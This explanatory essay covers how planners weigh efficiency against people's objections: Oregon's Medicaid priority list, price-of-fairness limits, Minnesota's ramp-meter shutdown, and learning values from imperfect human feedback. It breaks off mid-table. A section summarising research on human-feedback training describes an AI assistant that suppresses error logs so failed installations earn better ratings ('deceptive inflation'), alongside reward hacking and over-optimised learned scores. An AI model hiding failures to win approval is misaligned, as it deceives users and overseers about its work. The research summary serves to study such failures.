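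The first list came out in May 1990, and people hated it. Perry and Hotze (2011) report in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* that it might have led the state to cover tooth caps but not emergency surgery for appendicitis. DiPrete and Coffman report in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that it also conflicted substantially with the judgement of every commissioner, doctor or not. Cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious illnesses.

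The arithmetic makes such results unsurprising. Baker gives the appendectomy's price as $122 per quality-adjusted year. Suppose a tooth cap costs $40 and raises a patient's quality of life by 0.08 for four years. The cap then adds 0.32 quality-adjusted years at $125 per year, which ranks it just below the appendectomy. At $39, it would rank just above. An operation that saves 50 healthy years at $122 each costs $6,100. The same money would buy 152 caps at $40, worth about 49 years. The formula therefore treats 152 capped teeth as nearly as good as saving one person's life.

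### Three diagnoses

The physician David Hadorn argued in 1991 that the list conflicted with the *rule of rescue*, people's powerful urge to save a life in danger, whatever it costs. He thought this urge could not be reconciled with cost-effectiveness analysis. Better data would not resolve the conflict, because 152 caps can outweigh a life even when every number is accurate.

The rule of rescue can mean that an identifiable person, such as Coby Howard, matters more to us than a stranger in equal danger. That is hard to defend as a principle for a health system, since the strangers die too. The rule can also mean that preventing one death matters more than many small improvements, whoever the patient is. The objections to the 1990 list largely reflected this second belief, because nobody knew which Oregonians would get appendicitis. People who think moral intuitions are unreliable may still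 call it a mistake, but they would have to explain why tiny benefits to enough people should outweigh a life.

The health-policy expert David Eddy defended surprising rankings in principle. According to Baker's summary of Eddy's 1991 article, he argued that cost-effectiveness analysis would be pointless if it only confirmed what people already believed, and that some critics had forgotten about costs. Someone who sees "tooth cap" ranked above "appendectomy" may think the state values the cap more, but the list compares the benefit per dollar of each treatment.

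But Eddy didn't think that Oregon had applied the method well. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter responding to his article, summarises the problems he found as errors in the data, the omission of important values such as the rule of rescue, and the misapplication of a particular method. The data errors included wrong costs and vague descriptions of health. For example, the scale that Oregon adapted put a lisp and a complete inability to speak under the same item, with the same weight.

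In *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996) used rank correlations to compare Oregon's lists with cost-effectiveness estimates from published studies and with the commission's own estimates. A correlation of +1 means two lists are in the same order, 0 means their orders are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

| Oregon's list | Correlation with published estimates | Correlation with Oregon's own estimates |
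|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −0.08 | +0.99 |
| 1991 | +0.39 | +0.06 |
| 1992 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| 1993 | +0.24 | −0.03 |

The commission followed its formula almost exactly in 1990, as the +0.99 shows, but the −0.08 shows that the resulting order was essentially unrelated to what economists had found elsewhere. Published studies have their own errors and their methods vary, but such a large disagreement makes it doubtful that the 1990 list was close to optimal even by its own objective. Some people who called the list absurd may therefore have been reacting to bad data.

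The commissioners' objections seem to have moved the list closer to the formula's own goal of ranking by cost-effectiveness. The commission dropped the formula after 1990 and relied much more on judgement, yet the 1991 list agreed better with published cost-effectiveness than the computed list had. The correlation of +0.39 is modest, however, and the formula might have done as well with better data.

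Tengs and colleagues show that the list's data had a serious problem, whereas Hadorn's argument is about what people would think of an accurate list. Both can be right, and Eddy's diagnosis includes both.

The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) also objects that the formula counted only cures and improvements in functioning as benefits of medicine. It points out that Medicaid spent more on nursing homes than on any other service, although nursing homes cure few people. Patients also want someone to look after them, and correcting the costs would not have added this benefit to the formula.

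### How the commission rebuilt the list

The commission replaced the formula with 17 categories of care, ranked mainly by how important the public seemed to think them. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care and then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Comfort care was seventh, and treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. Effectiveness and cost affected the order only within each category. This worked much like a strict order of priorities, in which no number of tooth caps can outweigh a life-saving operation.

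The commissioners then moved individual treatments "by hand" where the order still looked wrong to them. In effect, they were overriding their own method.

The 1991 list had more than 700 lines, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, judged that the plan would clearly benefit about 120,000 newly insured people but could not tell whether existing patients would gain or lose overall. In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan, saying the list undervalued the lives of people with disabilities.

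Quality scores can have that effect. For example, if a disabled person's health scores 0.7, saving their life and giving them 40 more years counts as 28 years, while doing the same for a healthy person counts as 40. The commissioners denied that their method was biased, but they agreed to remove the survey results. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme, write that many of the public's values still influenced the list through the commissioners' judgement.

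The next version ranked treatments by a different method, which considered the risk of death or disability with and without treatment. Bodenheimer reports that 85% of the items ended up in almost the same place. This is only weak evidence that the first order was right, because the same commission made both lists and used its own judgement in each. The commission also lacked a balanced picture of public opinion, since two-thirds of the people who attended its community forums were health-care providers and only 5% were Medicaid patients.

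The plan began in February 1994, and within about three years Bodenheimer found that complaints about the list were rare. This doesn't show that people had come to agree with the ranking, because the plan had added more benefits than it removed, and most treatments below the funding line did little good. Doctors also found ways around the list, for instance by recording a diagnosis that the state would cover. Most patients belonged to health plans that received a fixed payment per patient and could choose to pay for treatments below the line. One of these health plans approved a $75,000 course of chemotherapy and a bone-marrow transplant for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour, although nobody had proved that the treatment worked, which shows that people still felt the urge to rescue a particular child.

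A complete revision in 2006 brought back a formula, but with a weight for each category: 100 for maternity and newborn care, 95 for prevention, 75 for managing chronic disease, 40 for treating fatal conditions and 5 for conditions that clear up by themselves. The commission multiplied the weight by scores for factors such as suffering and effectiveness, and used cost only to break ties. If those scores were equal, treating a fatal condition counted eight times as much as treating one that would clear up by itself.

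Prevention now had more than twice the weight of rescue. DiPrete and Coffman expected virtually the same treatments to go unfunded after rescue moved down the list, so the new weights are weak evidence that the commissioners had changed their minds about the value of saving people in immediate danger. Rankings near the funding line are better evidence of people's values, because funding one treatment there means not funding another.

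Oregon's list is about to lose its original purpose. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Phase-out Plan for the Waiver Authority Related to the Prioritized List* (2026), the state funds 470 of the list's 641 lines. From 1 January 2027, federal terms will no longer allow the state to refuse a treatment because of its rank, and the list will guide only decisions about whether care is medically necessary. The agency estimates that the extra treatments will raise its payments to health plans by about 0.7%.

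### Telling the causes apart

An objection alone rarely shows why someone made it. A commissioner who says that appendectomies should rank higher may have overlooked the difference in cost, spotted an error in the data, or given more weight to saving lives than the formula does. Investigators can learn more by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the person still objects.

| What investigators do or observe | If the person misjudged the plan | If somebody lacked a fact | If the formula omits a value |
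|---|---|---|---|
| Give the person the facts the system used | They still object | They drop the objection, or name a fact that the system lacks | They still object |
| Work out the results of the plan they wanted | They drop the objection | They may show that the comparison uses wrong data | They still object |
| Look at who overrides, and when | People who are tired, rushed or inexperienced | People who know the place or the case | People who share an aim, in many different places |
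| Measure the results of the override | Worse on the person's own aims | Better on the system's objective, if the person had the missing fact | Worse on the system's objective, better on another measure |

The third row can help even when nobody has recorded people's reasons. Ibanez and Toffel (2020) found that food-safety inspectors reported fewer violations towards the end of the working day. An inspector's tiredness doesn't make a kitchen cleaner, so that pattern suggests error. If inspectors were instead stricter with one type of oven at all hours, that would suggest they knew something about the oven.

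For the fourth row, an experiment would give the strongest evidence. When drivers want to leave the planned route, a company could let a random half of them do so and ask the rest to follow it. Drivers, customers and managers would first agree on what to measure, such as travel time, failed deliveries, complaints and near-accidents. The experiment would provide the real travel times for the computed routes that the Shanghai study lacks. It would be wrong to run it where a driver has spotted a danger, and a similar experiment wouldn't be acceptable for most decisions about patients or defendants.

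If someone still objects after seeing the facts and the comparison, the objection may not reflect a value that designers should add. The person may distrust the figures, or be protecting their own interests, like the drivers who invented failed deliveries. They may also be applying a rule of thumb too rigidly, as people seem to have done in the airbag experiment. To distinguish a value from a rule of thumb, investigators can ask what the person would give up for it. Someone who would fund the appendectomy instead of 152 tooth caps, even if it meant going without a cap themselves, has stated a priority that a formula could include.

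Oregon's commissioners could have corrected the costs and the health descriptions, run the same formula again and checked whether the new ranking still looked wrong. They abandoned the formula instead, so the reaction to the 1990 list can't show how many people would have rejected an accurate list.

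## What it costs to give people what they expect

Meeting a justified objection to a plan can still make the total worse, as moving the clinic to the middle of the road did. Mathematicians have worked out how large such losses can get, and an experiment on Minnesota's freeways gives some idea of what people gained in return for one of them.

### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, defined the price of fairness as the share of the largest possible total benefit that a planner loses by choosing a fair plan instead:

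price of fairness = (largest total − total under the fair plan) / largest total

If the most efficient plan produces 100 units of benefit and the fair one produces 90, the price is 10%.

*The Price of Fairness* proves limits on how much total benefit is lost by choosing a fair allocation over the one with the largest total. If each of *n* people would get the same benefit when the planner served only them, the fraction lost is at most 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* under proportional fairness and at most 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² under maximin, the rule that puts the worst-off person first.

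Suppose two patients share an hour of a therapist's time. One needs 30 minutes for the full benefit, the other needs 60, and less time gives a proportionally smaller benefit. Giving each patient 30 minutes produces the largest total, 1.5, because one gets the full benefit and the other gets half. Maximin gives the first patient 20 minutes and the second 40, so each gets two-thirds of the full benefit. The total is then 1.33, which is 11% less, and this loss is the maximin limit for two people.

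The limits rise with *n* because a larger group can contain a few people who are easy to help and many who are hard to help. Suppose 100 patients share the hour, and ten need six minutes each while the other ninety each need the full hour. The efficient plan fully treats the ten and leaves out the rest, for a total benefit of 10. Proportional fairness gives everybody 36 seconds. Each of the ten then gets a tenth of the full benefit and each of the ninety gets a hundredth, for a total of 1.9, so the price of fairness is 81%. With only two patients, the planner can't divert nearly as much time to those who need the most.

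Cao, Ding and Granot later found the exact limits in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023, revised 2025). The original limit for proportional fairness was exact only when the number of people, *n*, is a square number, such as 4 or 100. The new limit is noticeably tighter for two people but almost the same for ten.

| Number of people | Proportional fairness, 2011 limit | Proportional fairness, exact limit | Maximin |
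|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

All of these figures depend on the assumption that everybody has the same maximum benefit. That is reasonable if the numbers only express preferences, since a planner can then score each person's favourite outcome as 1. But Cao and colleagues point out that the assumption doesn't work for years of life, minutes of delay or money, where the units have a real meaning and one person may have more to gain than another.

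Losses can be larger when people's maximums are unequal, because time given to one person may come from somebody who would have benefited far more. One user of the machine could make 10 units in an hour and the other could make 1. Giving them half an hour each reduces output by 45%, the largest loss proportional fairness can cause for two people with those maximums. The loss is greatest when one person could benefit enormously and the others hardly at all. Proportional fairness still guarantees each of *n* people at least 1/*n* of their own maximum, so the total benefit always falls by less than 1 − 1/*n*, which is 50% for two people and 90% for ten.

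The percentage also depends on the baseline the planner uses. Moving the clinic from kilometre 0 to kilometre 3 increases total travel by 80%. But if all 100 people would have to travel 40 km to a hospital without the clinic, it saves 3,700 person-km at kilometre 0 and 3,460 at kilometre 3, so the move loses only 6.5% of the benefit. At kilometre 15 the clinic saves 2,500 person-km, a loss of 32%.

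### Losses in practice

The theorems describe the worst possible case, and real problems are often much milder. Among the studies that Cao and colleagues review, Dickerson and colleagues (2014) showed that the price of fairness is small in the standard model of kidney exchange, and also measured it on real and simulated data. Hasankhani and Khademi (2022) calculated it for the US heart transplant system and found that it was lower for proportional fairness than for maximin, as the theory suggests.

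Meeting people's expectations also meant only a small loss in most of the earlier examples. The heart policy learned from questionnaires reduced the years of life gained per donor by only about 1%. Tidier routes usually cost a few per cent more, though the increase was much larger in the waste-collection study.

The results are mild partly because many problems have plenty of plans almost as good as the best one, and some of those are fairer. The worst cases have no such plans. A designer can also stop well short of full maximin, whereas the theorems assume that the planner applies the fairness criterion strictly.

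Even a small percentage loss can affect many people. Surgeons in the United States performed 25,490 kidney transplants in 2021, so a rule that reduced that number by 1% would have meant about 255 fewer transplants. Whether that is acceptable depends on who would get the remaining kidneys, which the price of fairness doesn't measure.

### Switching off the ramp meters

A ramp meter is a traffic signal on a freeway entry ramp that holds cars and releases them gradually. This smooths merging and helps keep traffic below the level at which the freeway jams. Minnesota's transport department had installed about 430 of them around the Twin Cities of Minneapolis and St Paul.

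By the late 1990s some drivers were waiting more than 20 minutes at a ramp, according to transport researcher David Levinson in Streets.mn's *Metering Motoring*. He recalls that the engineers didn't treat ramp delay as an important measure, because they reasoned that if the freeway carried more cars at higher speeds, total delay must be falling. Their chief told a newspaper that he would encourage drivers with long waits and no faster route to change jobs or move.

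A state senator campaigned against the meters, and in 2000 the legislature ordered an experiment. The department's engineers had predicted that a shutdown would be catastrophic. The consulting firm Cambridge Systematics measured traffic with the meters on from 11 September to 15 October, and the department switched them off on 16 October for almost eight weeks. The table gives peak-period averages on four freeways, from the firm's *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001).

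| Measure | Meters on | Meters off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per route in the peak period | 14,442 | 13,168 | −9% |
| Freeway speed | 53.5 mph | 46.1 mph | −14% |
| Freeway travel time, over about nine miles | 10.8 min | 13.2 min | +22% |
| Typical variation in that time (standard deviation) | 2.1 min | 4.0 min | +91% |
| Time on the entry ramp | 2.6 min | 0.3 min | −2.3 min |
| Crashes on metered freeways and ramps | 377 (adjusted for the season) | 476 | +26% |

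The freeways clearly worked worse without the meters, though not catastrophically. The comparison isn't perfect, because the weeks without meters came later in the autumn, when evenings are darker and the weather is worse. Cambridge Systematics adjusted the crash figures for this but not the speeds, so some of the slowdown may have been seasonal.

For the average driver, however, the meters saved hardly any time. A driver who waited at a ramp and then drove the whole nine miles gained about two and a half minutes on the freeway and lost almost as much on the ramp, so the saving was roughly ten seconds. Cambridge Systematics valued the meters' benefits at $40 million a year, but only about $250,000 of that was for shorter journeys. More predictable journeys accounted for $25.4 million and fewer crashes for $18.2 million. Lower emissions added $4.1 million, and extra fuel subtracted $8 million.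 (The firm's second report gives a far lower figure for the extra fuel, 22,246 gallons a year instead of 5.5 million.)

### Who gained and who lost

At the average saving per mile, a driver had to travel about eight and a half miles on the freeway to make up for the average wait. Shorter trips took longer with the meters on. *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters*, a study for the transport department, found a shorter break-even distance on Highway 169, where the meters helped drivers who travelled more than three exits and hurt the others. Levinson and Zhang (2006), in *Ramp Meters on Trial*, analysed several freeways in the afternoon peak and found that long trips benefited most. They concluded that meters generally improve traffic on the freeway but may not shorten whole trips when the wait at the ramp is included.

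Some drivers got the benefit without waiting. Only 54% of peak-period travellers on the test routes regularly met a working meter. The others included people who joined the freeway outside the metered area, often on long commutes from the outer suburbs, and people in carpool lanes that bypassed the queue. According to Cambridge Systematics, Detroit metered ramps near the city centre only in the off-peak direction for equity reasons.

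The effects also varied by road and time of day. On southbound I-494 in the morning, the meters saved drivers 4.9 minutes on the freeway but made them wait 2.8 minutes. Northbound in the afternoon, they saved drivers 1.3 minutes but made them wait 3.7 minutes. Someone who commuted both ways along the full test route therefore gained about two minutes in the morning and lost slightly more on the way home.

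### What shorter waits cost

After the experiment, the department left some meters off, ran the others for only four hours a day and made them release cars faster. Observers who returned in September 2001 saw no queues at the ramps in the study area. Cambridge Systematics' *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) compared this interim system with full metering. Freeway speeds were 5–10% lower than in 2000, and the freeways carried 5% less traffic. Crashes in the first seven months of 2001 were 15% higher than in the same months of 1998 to 2000.

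Speeds may have fallen by more than that. Both studies measured about 12 miles of I-94, and according to Cambridge Systematics' own figures for that road, average afternoon speeds fell from 49.8 mph to 41.8 eastbound (16%) and from 54.4 mph to 34.4 westbound (37%). The 2001 measurements covered less than three weeks, beginning the day before the 11 September attacks, so they may not represent a normal autumn.

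The firm also surveyed about 250 travellers before the shutdown, another 250 during it and 500 in autumn 2001, asking each time what should happen to the meters.

| When people answered | Continue as now | Modify | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2000, meters on | 24% | 55% | 21% |
| Autumn 2000, meters off | 8% | 70% | 23% |
| Autumn 2001, interim system | 26% | 60% | 14% |

Support for a complete shutdown fell by a third between the first survey and the last, more than chance would usually produce with samples of this size. The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the study, *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002), attributes the drop to the shorter waits. Average satisfaction with the meters rose from 5.0 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. The interim system had made the meters more tolerable, but most people still wanted changes.

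The drop in speed and the drop in opposition do not describe the permanent system, which the Minnesota Department of Transportation began to introduce in March 2002, after the surveys. Cambridge Systematics presented this system as a new balance between efficiency and public consent. It limits waits to four minutes on local ramps and two minutes on ramps between freeways. A later study for the department found that the system was generally beneficial but that reducing ramp delays had made the freeways perform worse.

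The size of this trade-off isn't fixed, though. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes a field test of a still newer method, which detects bottlenecks as they form and determines when each meter turns on. It improved traffic on both the freeways and the ramps compared with the same months of the previous year. Some of the apparent loss from making metering fairer may therefore come from using an older algorithm.

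### A misperception or a fair exchange?

The surveys offer some support for the view that the public misjudged the meters. Drivers mostly reported average waits of five to six minutes, but the measured average was 2.3 minutes. Drivers experience the wait but can't see the jams that the meters prevent or know which crashes they avoided. On this view, the state accepted slower freeways and more crashes to placate people who had overestimated the harm.

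The shutdown let drivers experience traffic without the meters, but it changed their minds only partly. Respondents tended to think that traffic had got worse, and they appreciated the purpose of metering more. But they also agreed more strongly that the waits had been too long, and support for a permanent shutdown hardly changed. Support for continuing "as now" fell to 8%, but this is hard to interpret because the meters were off when people answered. If drivers had objected only because they didn't know what the meters did, eight weeks without them should have weakened the objection.

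Opinions also matched people's interests. People with the longest trips had gained most from the meters, and they were the most likely to say that traffic had got worse and the least likely to want the shutdown to continue. People with short trips had good reason to be less impressed by the meters, even if they exaggerated their waits.

Defenders of the change can add that freeway speed was the wrong measure of the harm it did. If freeway times rose by 5–10% and the wait disappeared, an average trip over the nine-mile route became one to two minutes shorter. The I-94 figures are less favourable, since the eastbound afternoon trip took 2.4 minutes longer on the freeway and the average wait there had been only about 1.3 minutes. So it isn't clear that the average driver's trip got longer overall, and the new system spread delay more evenly between short and long trips.

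The 15% rise in crashes is serious and harder to defend as a fair exchange, since some of the people affected never complained about the meters. One year's figures aren't enough to determine how much of the rise the interim system caused, but crashes rose 26% during the shutdown, so the meters had probably prevented many. A fairer distribution of delay could justify some loss of speed, but justifying injuries would take a separate argument. The permanent four-minute limit is therefore easier to defend than the interim system, which had eliminated the wait.

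### The cost of a plan nobody uses

The price of fairness compares two plans as if both would go ahead, but an efficient plan that people reject produces no benefit. Bertsimas and colleagues cite air traffic research that had shown how to reduce the cost of delays dramatically. Airlines as a group stood to gain, but some would have done worse than under existing practice. The vast majority of the proposals were never put into use, ostensibly because the researchers had left fairness out.

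A planner can include the risk of rejection in the comparison. Suppose a fair plan gives up 10% of the possible benefit and has a 90% chance of adoption. On average it delivers 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the maximum. The efficient plan delivers more on average only if its own chance of adoption is above 81%. If the fair plan instead gave up 67%, the worst case for ten people under maximin, the efficient plan would need only about a 30% chance.

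When Boston withdrew its school hours, it lost the savings they would have brought. A schedule that saved half as much would have been better for the budget if families had accepted it. In the Twin Cities, the department let waits grow until the legislature intervened, and then had to shut off all the meters for almost eight weeks. Crashes in the study period exceeded the seasonal forecast by about 100. A limit on waits in 1999 might have prevented the shutdown, though the state would then have learned much less about what the meters did.

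These calculations have two weaknesses. Nobody knows the chance of adoption in advance, so a planner who dislikes a fair plan can always claim that the efficient one would have passed. The calculations also favour people who can block a plan, who aren't necessarily the people it treats unfairly. A planner who cared only about getting the clinic built would move it towards the ten if the mayor lived at kilometre 30, but would leave it at kilometre 0 if all ten were poor and nobody listened to them, even though their trips would be just as long.

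## Whether feedback from limited people can reveal their values

A planner willing to give up some speed or money to give people what they want still has to find out what they want. The evidence consists of choices, complaints and survey answers from people who make mistakes and see only some of a plan's effects. More data reduces some of the resulting errors but not others.

### One choice, two explanations

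Suppose the main road takes 10 minutes, a quiet street takes 12, and a driver always takes the quiet street. The driver may know both times and think that quiet is worth two extra minutes. Or the driver may care only about speed and wrongly believe that the main road takes 15 minutes. Software should keep the first driver on the quiet street and send the second down the main road, but their recorded choices are identical.

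Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even if we knew what a person would do in every situation, we couldn't rule out any values without assuming something about the person's mistakes. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a method of turning wants into actions, errors included. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some method would produce those actions.

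Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't resolve this ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and some of the simplest explanations by this measure are absurd. For example, the driver might want to do exactly what they do and never make a mistake, or want the opposite and get every decision wrong. A realistic explanation needs a longer program because it has to specify particular biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what somebody will pay for chocolate or for wine.

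This second argument is less secure than the first, which doesn't depend on simplicity. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the researchers offer only informal reasons for thinking that realistic explanations are long.

Yet people regularly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants attributed someone's choice of where to eat to the person's tastes or to a false belief, such as not knowing that a doughnut shop was open. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wants are sensible and which errors are typical, and that they didn't get these assumptions from observation alone. They call them *normative assumptions*. Software also needs some to work out what people want.

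### How much to assume

A modest assumption may be enough to infer what the driver wants. If they switch to the main road on hearing that it takes 10 minutes, and we assume they believed the news and acted on it, they probably wanted speed. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) likewise treats a person's behaviour, combined with knowledge of their irrationality, as enough to work out what they want.

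Errors can reveal how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Someone who always picks A over B shows only that they value A more. If they pick A 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that they value A one unit more than B. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that correctly modelled irrationality can reveal more about values than rational behaviour would. It also warns that wrongly assuming people are rational can be worse than learning nothing from their behaviour.

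No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how accurate one must be to infer a person's values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, the inferred values can be badly wrong even when the person behaves almost exactly as the model assumes. But the proof relies on the person departing from the model at precisely the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The paper also shows that, under a further condition, the average squared error in the inferred values is at most 2/*c* times the error in the model of the person, where *c* measures how sharply the data distinguish one set of values from another.

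An example shows why *c* matters. Suppose a driver finds two routes equally good. One takes 10 minutes and includes 1 km of quiet streets, and the other takes 10.5 minutes and includes 1.1 km. The driver seems to accept five extra minutes per extra kilometre of quiet streets. But if the driver believed that both routes took 10 minutes, the correct figure is zero. If the second route instead takes 20 minutes and includes 3 km of quiet streets, the same half-minute misjudgement only changes the estimate from 5 to 4.75. People's mistakes therefore distort the estimate less when the options are very different.

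Hong and colleagues also tested their idea with 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The software's estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved as its model of the players became more realistic, although it had only one number to learn.

Skalse and Abate (2024) object in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and never establish how often their other condition holds. Skalse and Abate find that very mild errors in the model of the person can produce very large errors in the inferred values. They note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that such errors matter less when software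 only has to imitate somebody.

### When judges see only part of the outcome

People with clear values can still reward the wrong plan if they can't see everything it does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers learn a score from people's comparisons and train an AI system to raise it.

In one example, an AI assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can try normally, which logs any errors, or suppress the error messages. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6 to the user, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −6 because the user doesn't know to fix it. A normal attempt is then worth 1 on average, and an attempt with errors suppressed is worth 0.

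After a hidden failure, however, the log is blank, and the user may think that the assistant never tried, an outcome worth 0. A user who thinks there is only a 20% chance that a blank log hides a failure will rate it at −1.2. Suppressing errors then appears worth 2.4, so training on this user's feedback favours it. Only a user who put the chance above two-thirds would reward the normal attempt.

If users are so suspicious that they assume a blank log means nothing happened, training can favour long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues prove that when feedback of this kind leads to the wrong behaviour, the system must show at least one of two faults. *Deceptive inflation* means making results look better than they are, and *overjustification* means giving up real value to avoid being underrated. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees.

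Route planners could face the same problem, because customers who rate a delivery know when their parcel arrived but not how fast the van drove past a school.

Software could correct for this if it knew what each judge believed when seeing each result. In four tests with a simulated judge, the ordinary method never found the best behaviour, while a corrected one found it three times, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. But the correction can't recover information missing from the feedback. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so no number of comparisons can show how the user values each case. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this work on modelling judges' beliefs and the ambiguity that remains.

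### Means mistaken for ends

Even a judge who sees everything may choose something for what it leads to rather than for its own sake. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier kinds of ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and wants to be healthy.

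Confusing the two can be disastrous when software optimises the result. The researchers describe a system that moves between an ordinary state worth 0, an unpleasant intermediate step worth −1 and a goal with a large reward. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each round takes 102 turns on average, with 100 spent waiting in the ordinary state, one at the intermediate step and one at the goal. Repeating this earns 99 every 102 turns, or about 0.97 a turn.

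People may approve of the intermediate step because it leads to the goal. If software learns from this approval to value the step at 5 instead of −1, completing a round seems to earn about 1.03 a turn, while staying at the step seems to earn 5. The software then stays at the step forever and actually earns −1 a turn, the worst possible average.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a standard learning method makes this mistake when people compare individual moves by what they expect to happen afterward. They cite an agent that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. To finish the level, it had to climb a ladder and get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

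This extreme failure requires a goal that the system can't reach often and a step that it can repeat. Choosing a clinic's site or planning a day's delivery route offers fewer chances to repeat a step, but a milder failure is still possible. If parents prefer schedules with more buses because they expect shorter rides, software might learn to treat extra buses as a benefit in themselves and add some that shorten nobody's ride.

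### Pooling people who disagree

The models so far assume feedback comes from one person. Planners usually have answers from many people, and combining them into one score can hide the disagreements that a fair plan has to address.

Suppose half of a district's families give a 7:30 start a rating of 10, 8:30 a rating of 8 and 9:30 a rating of 0, while the other half rate them 0, 8 and 10. Everyone gives the 8:30 compromise an 8, while the other two start times average 5. But if the district asks families to compare the start times in pairs, and each family always picks the one it prefers, every comparison splits evenly. A pooled Bradley–Terry model then gives 8:30 the same score as 7:30 and 9:30, each of which half the families rate 0.

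Pooling also makes weak preferences look the same as divided ones. If 60% of answers favour plan A over plan B, everyone may slightly prefer A, or 60% of people may strongly prefer A while 40% strongly prefer B. The pooled score is the same in both cases, but choosing A does much more harm in the second.

Keeping a separate formula for each person, as the heart-transplant researchers did before averaging, preserves this information. But Hong and colleagues acknowledge that learning values from behaviour doesn't specify whose values to learn or how to combine different people's.

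### Searching against a learned score

A learned score can agree with nearly all of people's judgements and still be dangerous to optimise. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured this with simulated robots. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure gets less reliable once it becomes a target.

In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. It started with behaviour copied from ten scripted demonstrations, and this behaviour already opened the drawer every time. At each moment, software generated 256 variations on the next 20 steps, scored them, and averaged them, giving more weight to those that scored well. The robot carried out the first step of the average, then the software repeated the process. A harder search puts more of the weight on the highest-scoring variations.

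One of the researchers judged 300 pairs of video clips without knowing which clip in each pair had the better true score. The resulting model agreed with 97% of the judgements that the researchers had kept out of its training.

| What the software optimised | Search | Average true score | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (copied behaviour) | None | 898 | 10 of 10 runs |
| True objective | Hard | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
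| Score learned from 500 simulated judgements | Gentle | 707 | 18 of 20 |
| The same | Hard | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| Score learned from 300 human judgements | Gentle | 851 | 20 of 20 |
| The same | Hard | 216 | 0 of 20 |

When the score was learned from human judgements, optimising hard for it reduced the robot's true performance by 76% compared with its starting behaviour. Optimising hard for the true objective improved performance, so the problem was in the learned score. In the tasks where hard optimisation reduced performance, the learned scores still agreed with 75–97% of the held-out judgements.

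Part of the explanation is that choosing the highest-scoring plan also favors plans whose scores are too high by mistake. If 256 plans are equally good and the scoring errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the top plan will look about 2.8 units better than it is. Adding more plans makes this worse. Searching harder can also lead the robot into situations that the training clips never covered. With the simulated judgements, the arm moved to an unfamiliar corner that the model rated highly, and with the human judgements it pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

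The model trained on 500 simulated judgements was 88% accurate on held-out clips, but its scores for the software's own proposals correlated only 0.07 with the true scores. The usual accuracy check misses this problem because it uses ordinary clips, while the software has to choose among slight variations on one plan.

The researcher was right on 97.6% of the comparisons they decided, but in 55 of the 300 pairs the two clips looked too similar to call. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the human answers with the true order of all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used the true order of only the pairs the researcher had been able to decide, it never opened the drawer. Success therefore depended on information about the small differences that the researcher couldn't see.

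Hard search does not always do damage. In a window-opening task, it helped regardless of how many judgements the model had learned from. With 2,000 simulated judgements, it became safe for the drawer task, but not for a plate-sliding task. A simulated hopping robot did worse under hard search even with the true objective, because it often fell and the software looked only 20 steps ahead.

### A limit on the search

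Bakshi and Bose propose limiting the search according to how wrong the score might be. They prove that the true gain from favouring some plans over others is at least

apparent gain − *σs*

where *σ* is the spread (standard deviation) of the scoring errors across the proposed plans, and *s* measures how unevenly the software weights the plans. If it divides the weight equally among the best *k* of *N* plans, *s* is √(*N*/*k* − 1).

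Suppose the scores of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and *σ* is 0.5.

| Plans that share the weight | Apparent gain | *s* | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 128 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
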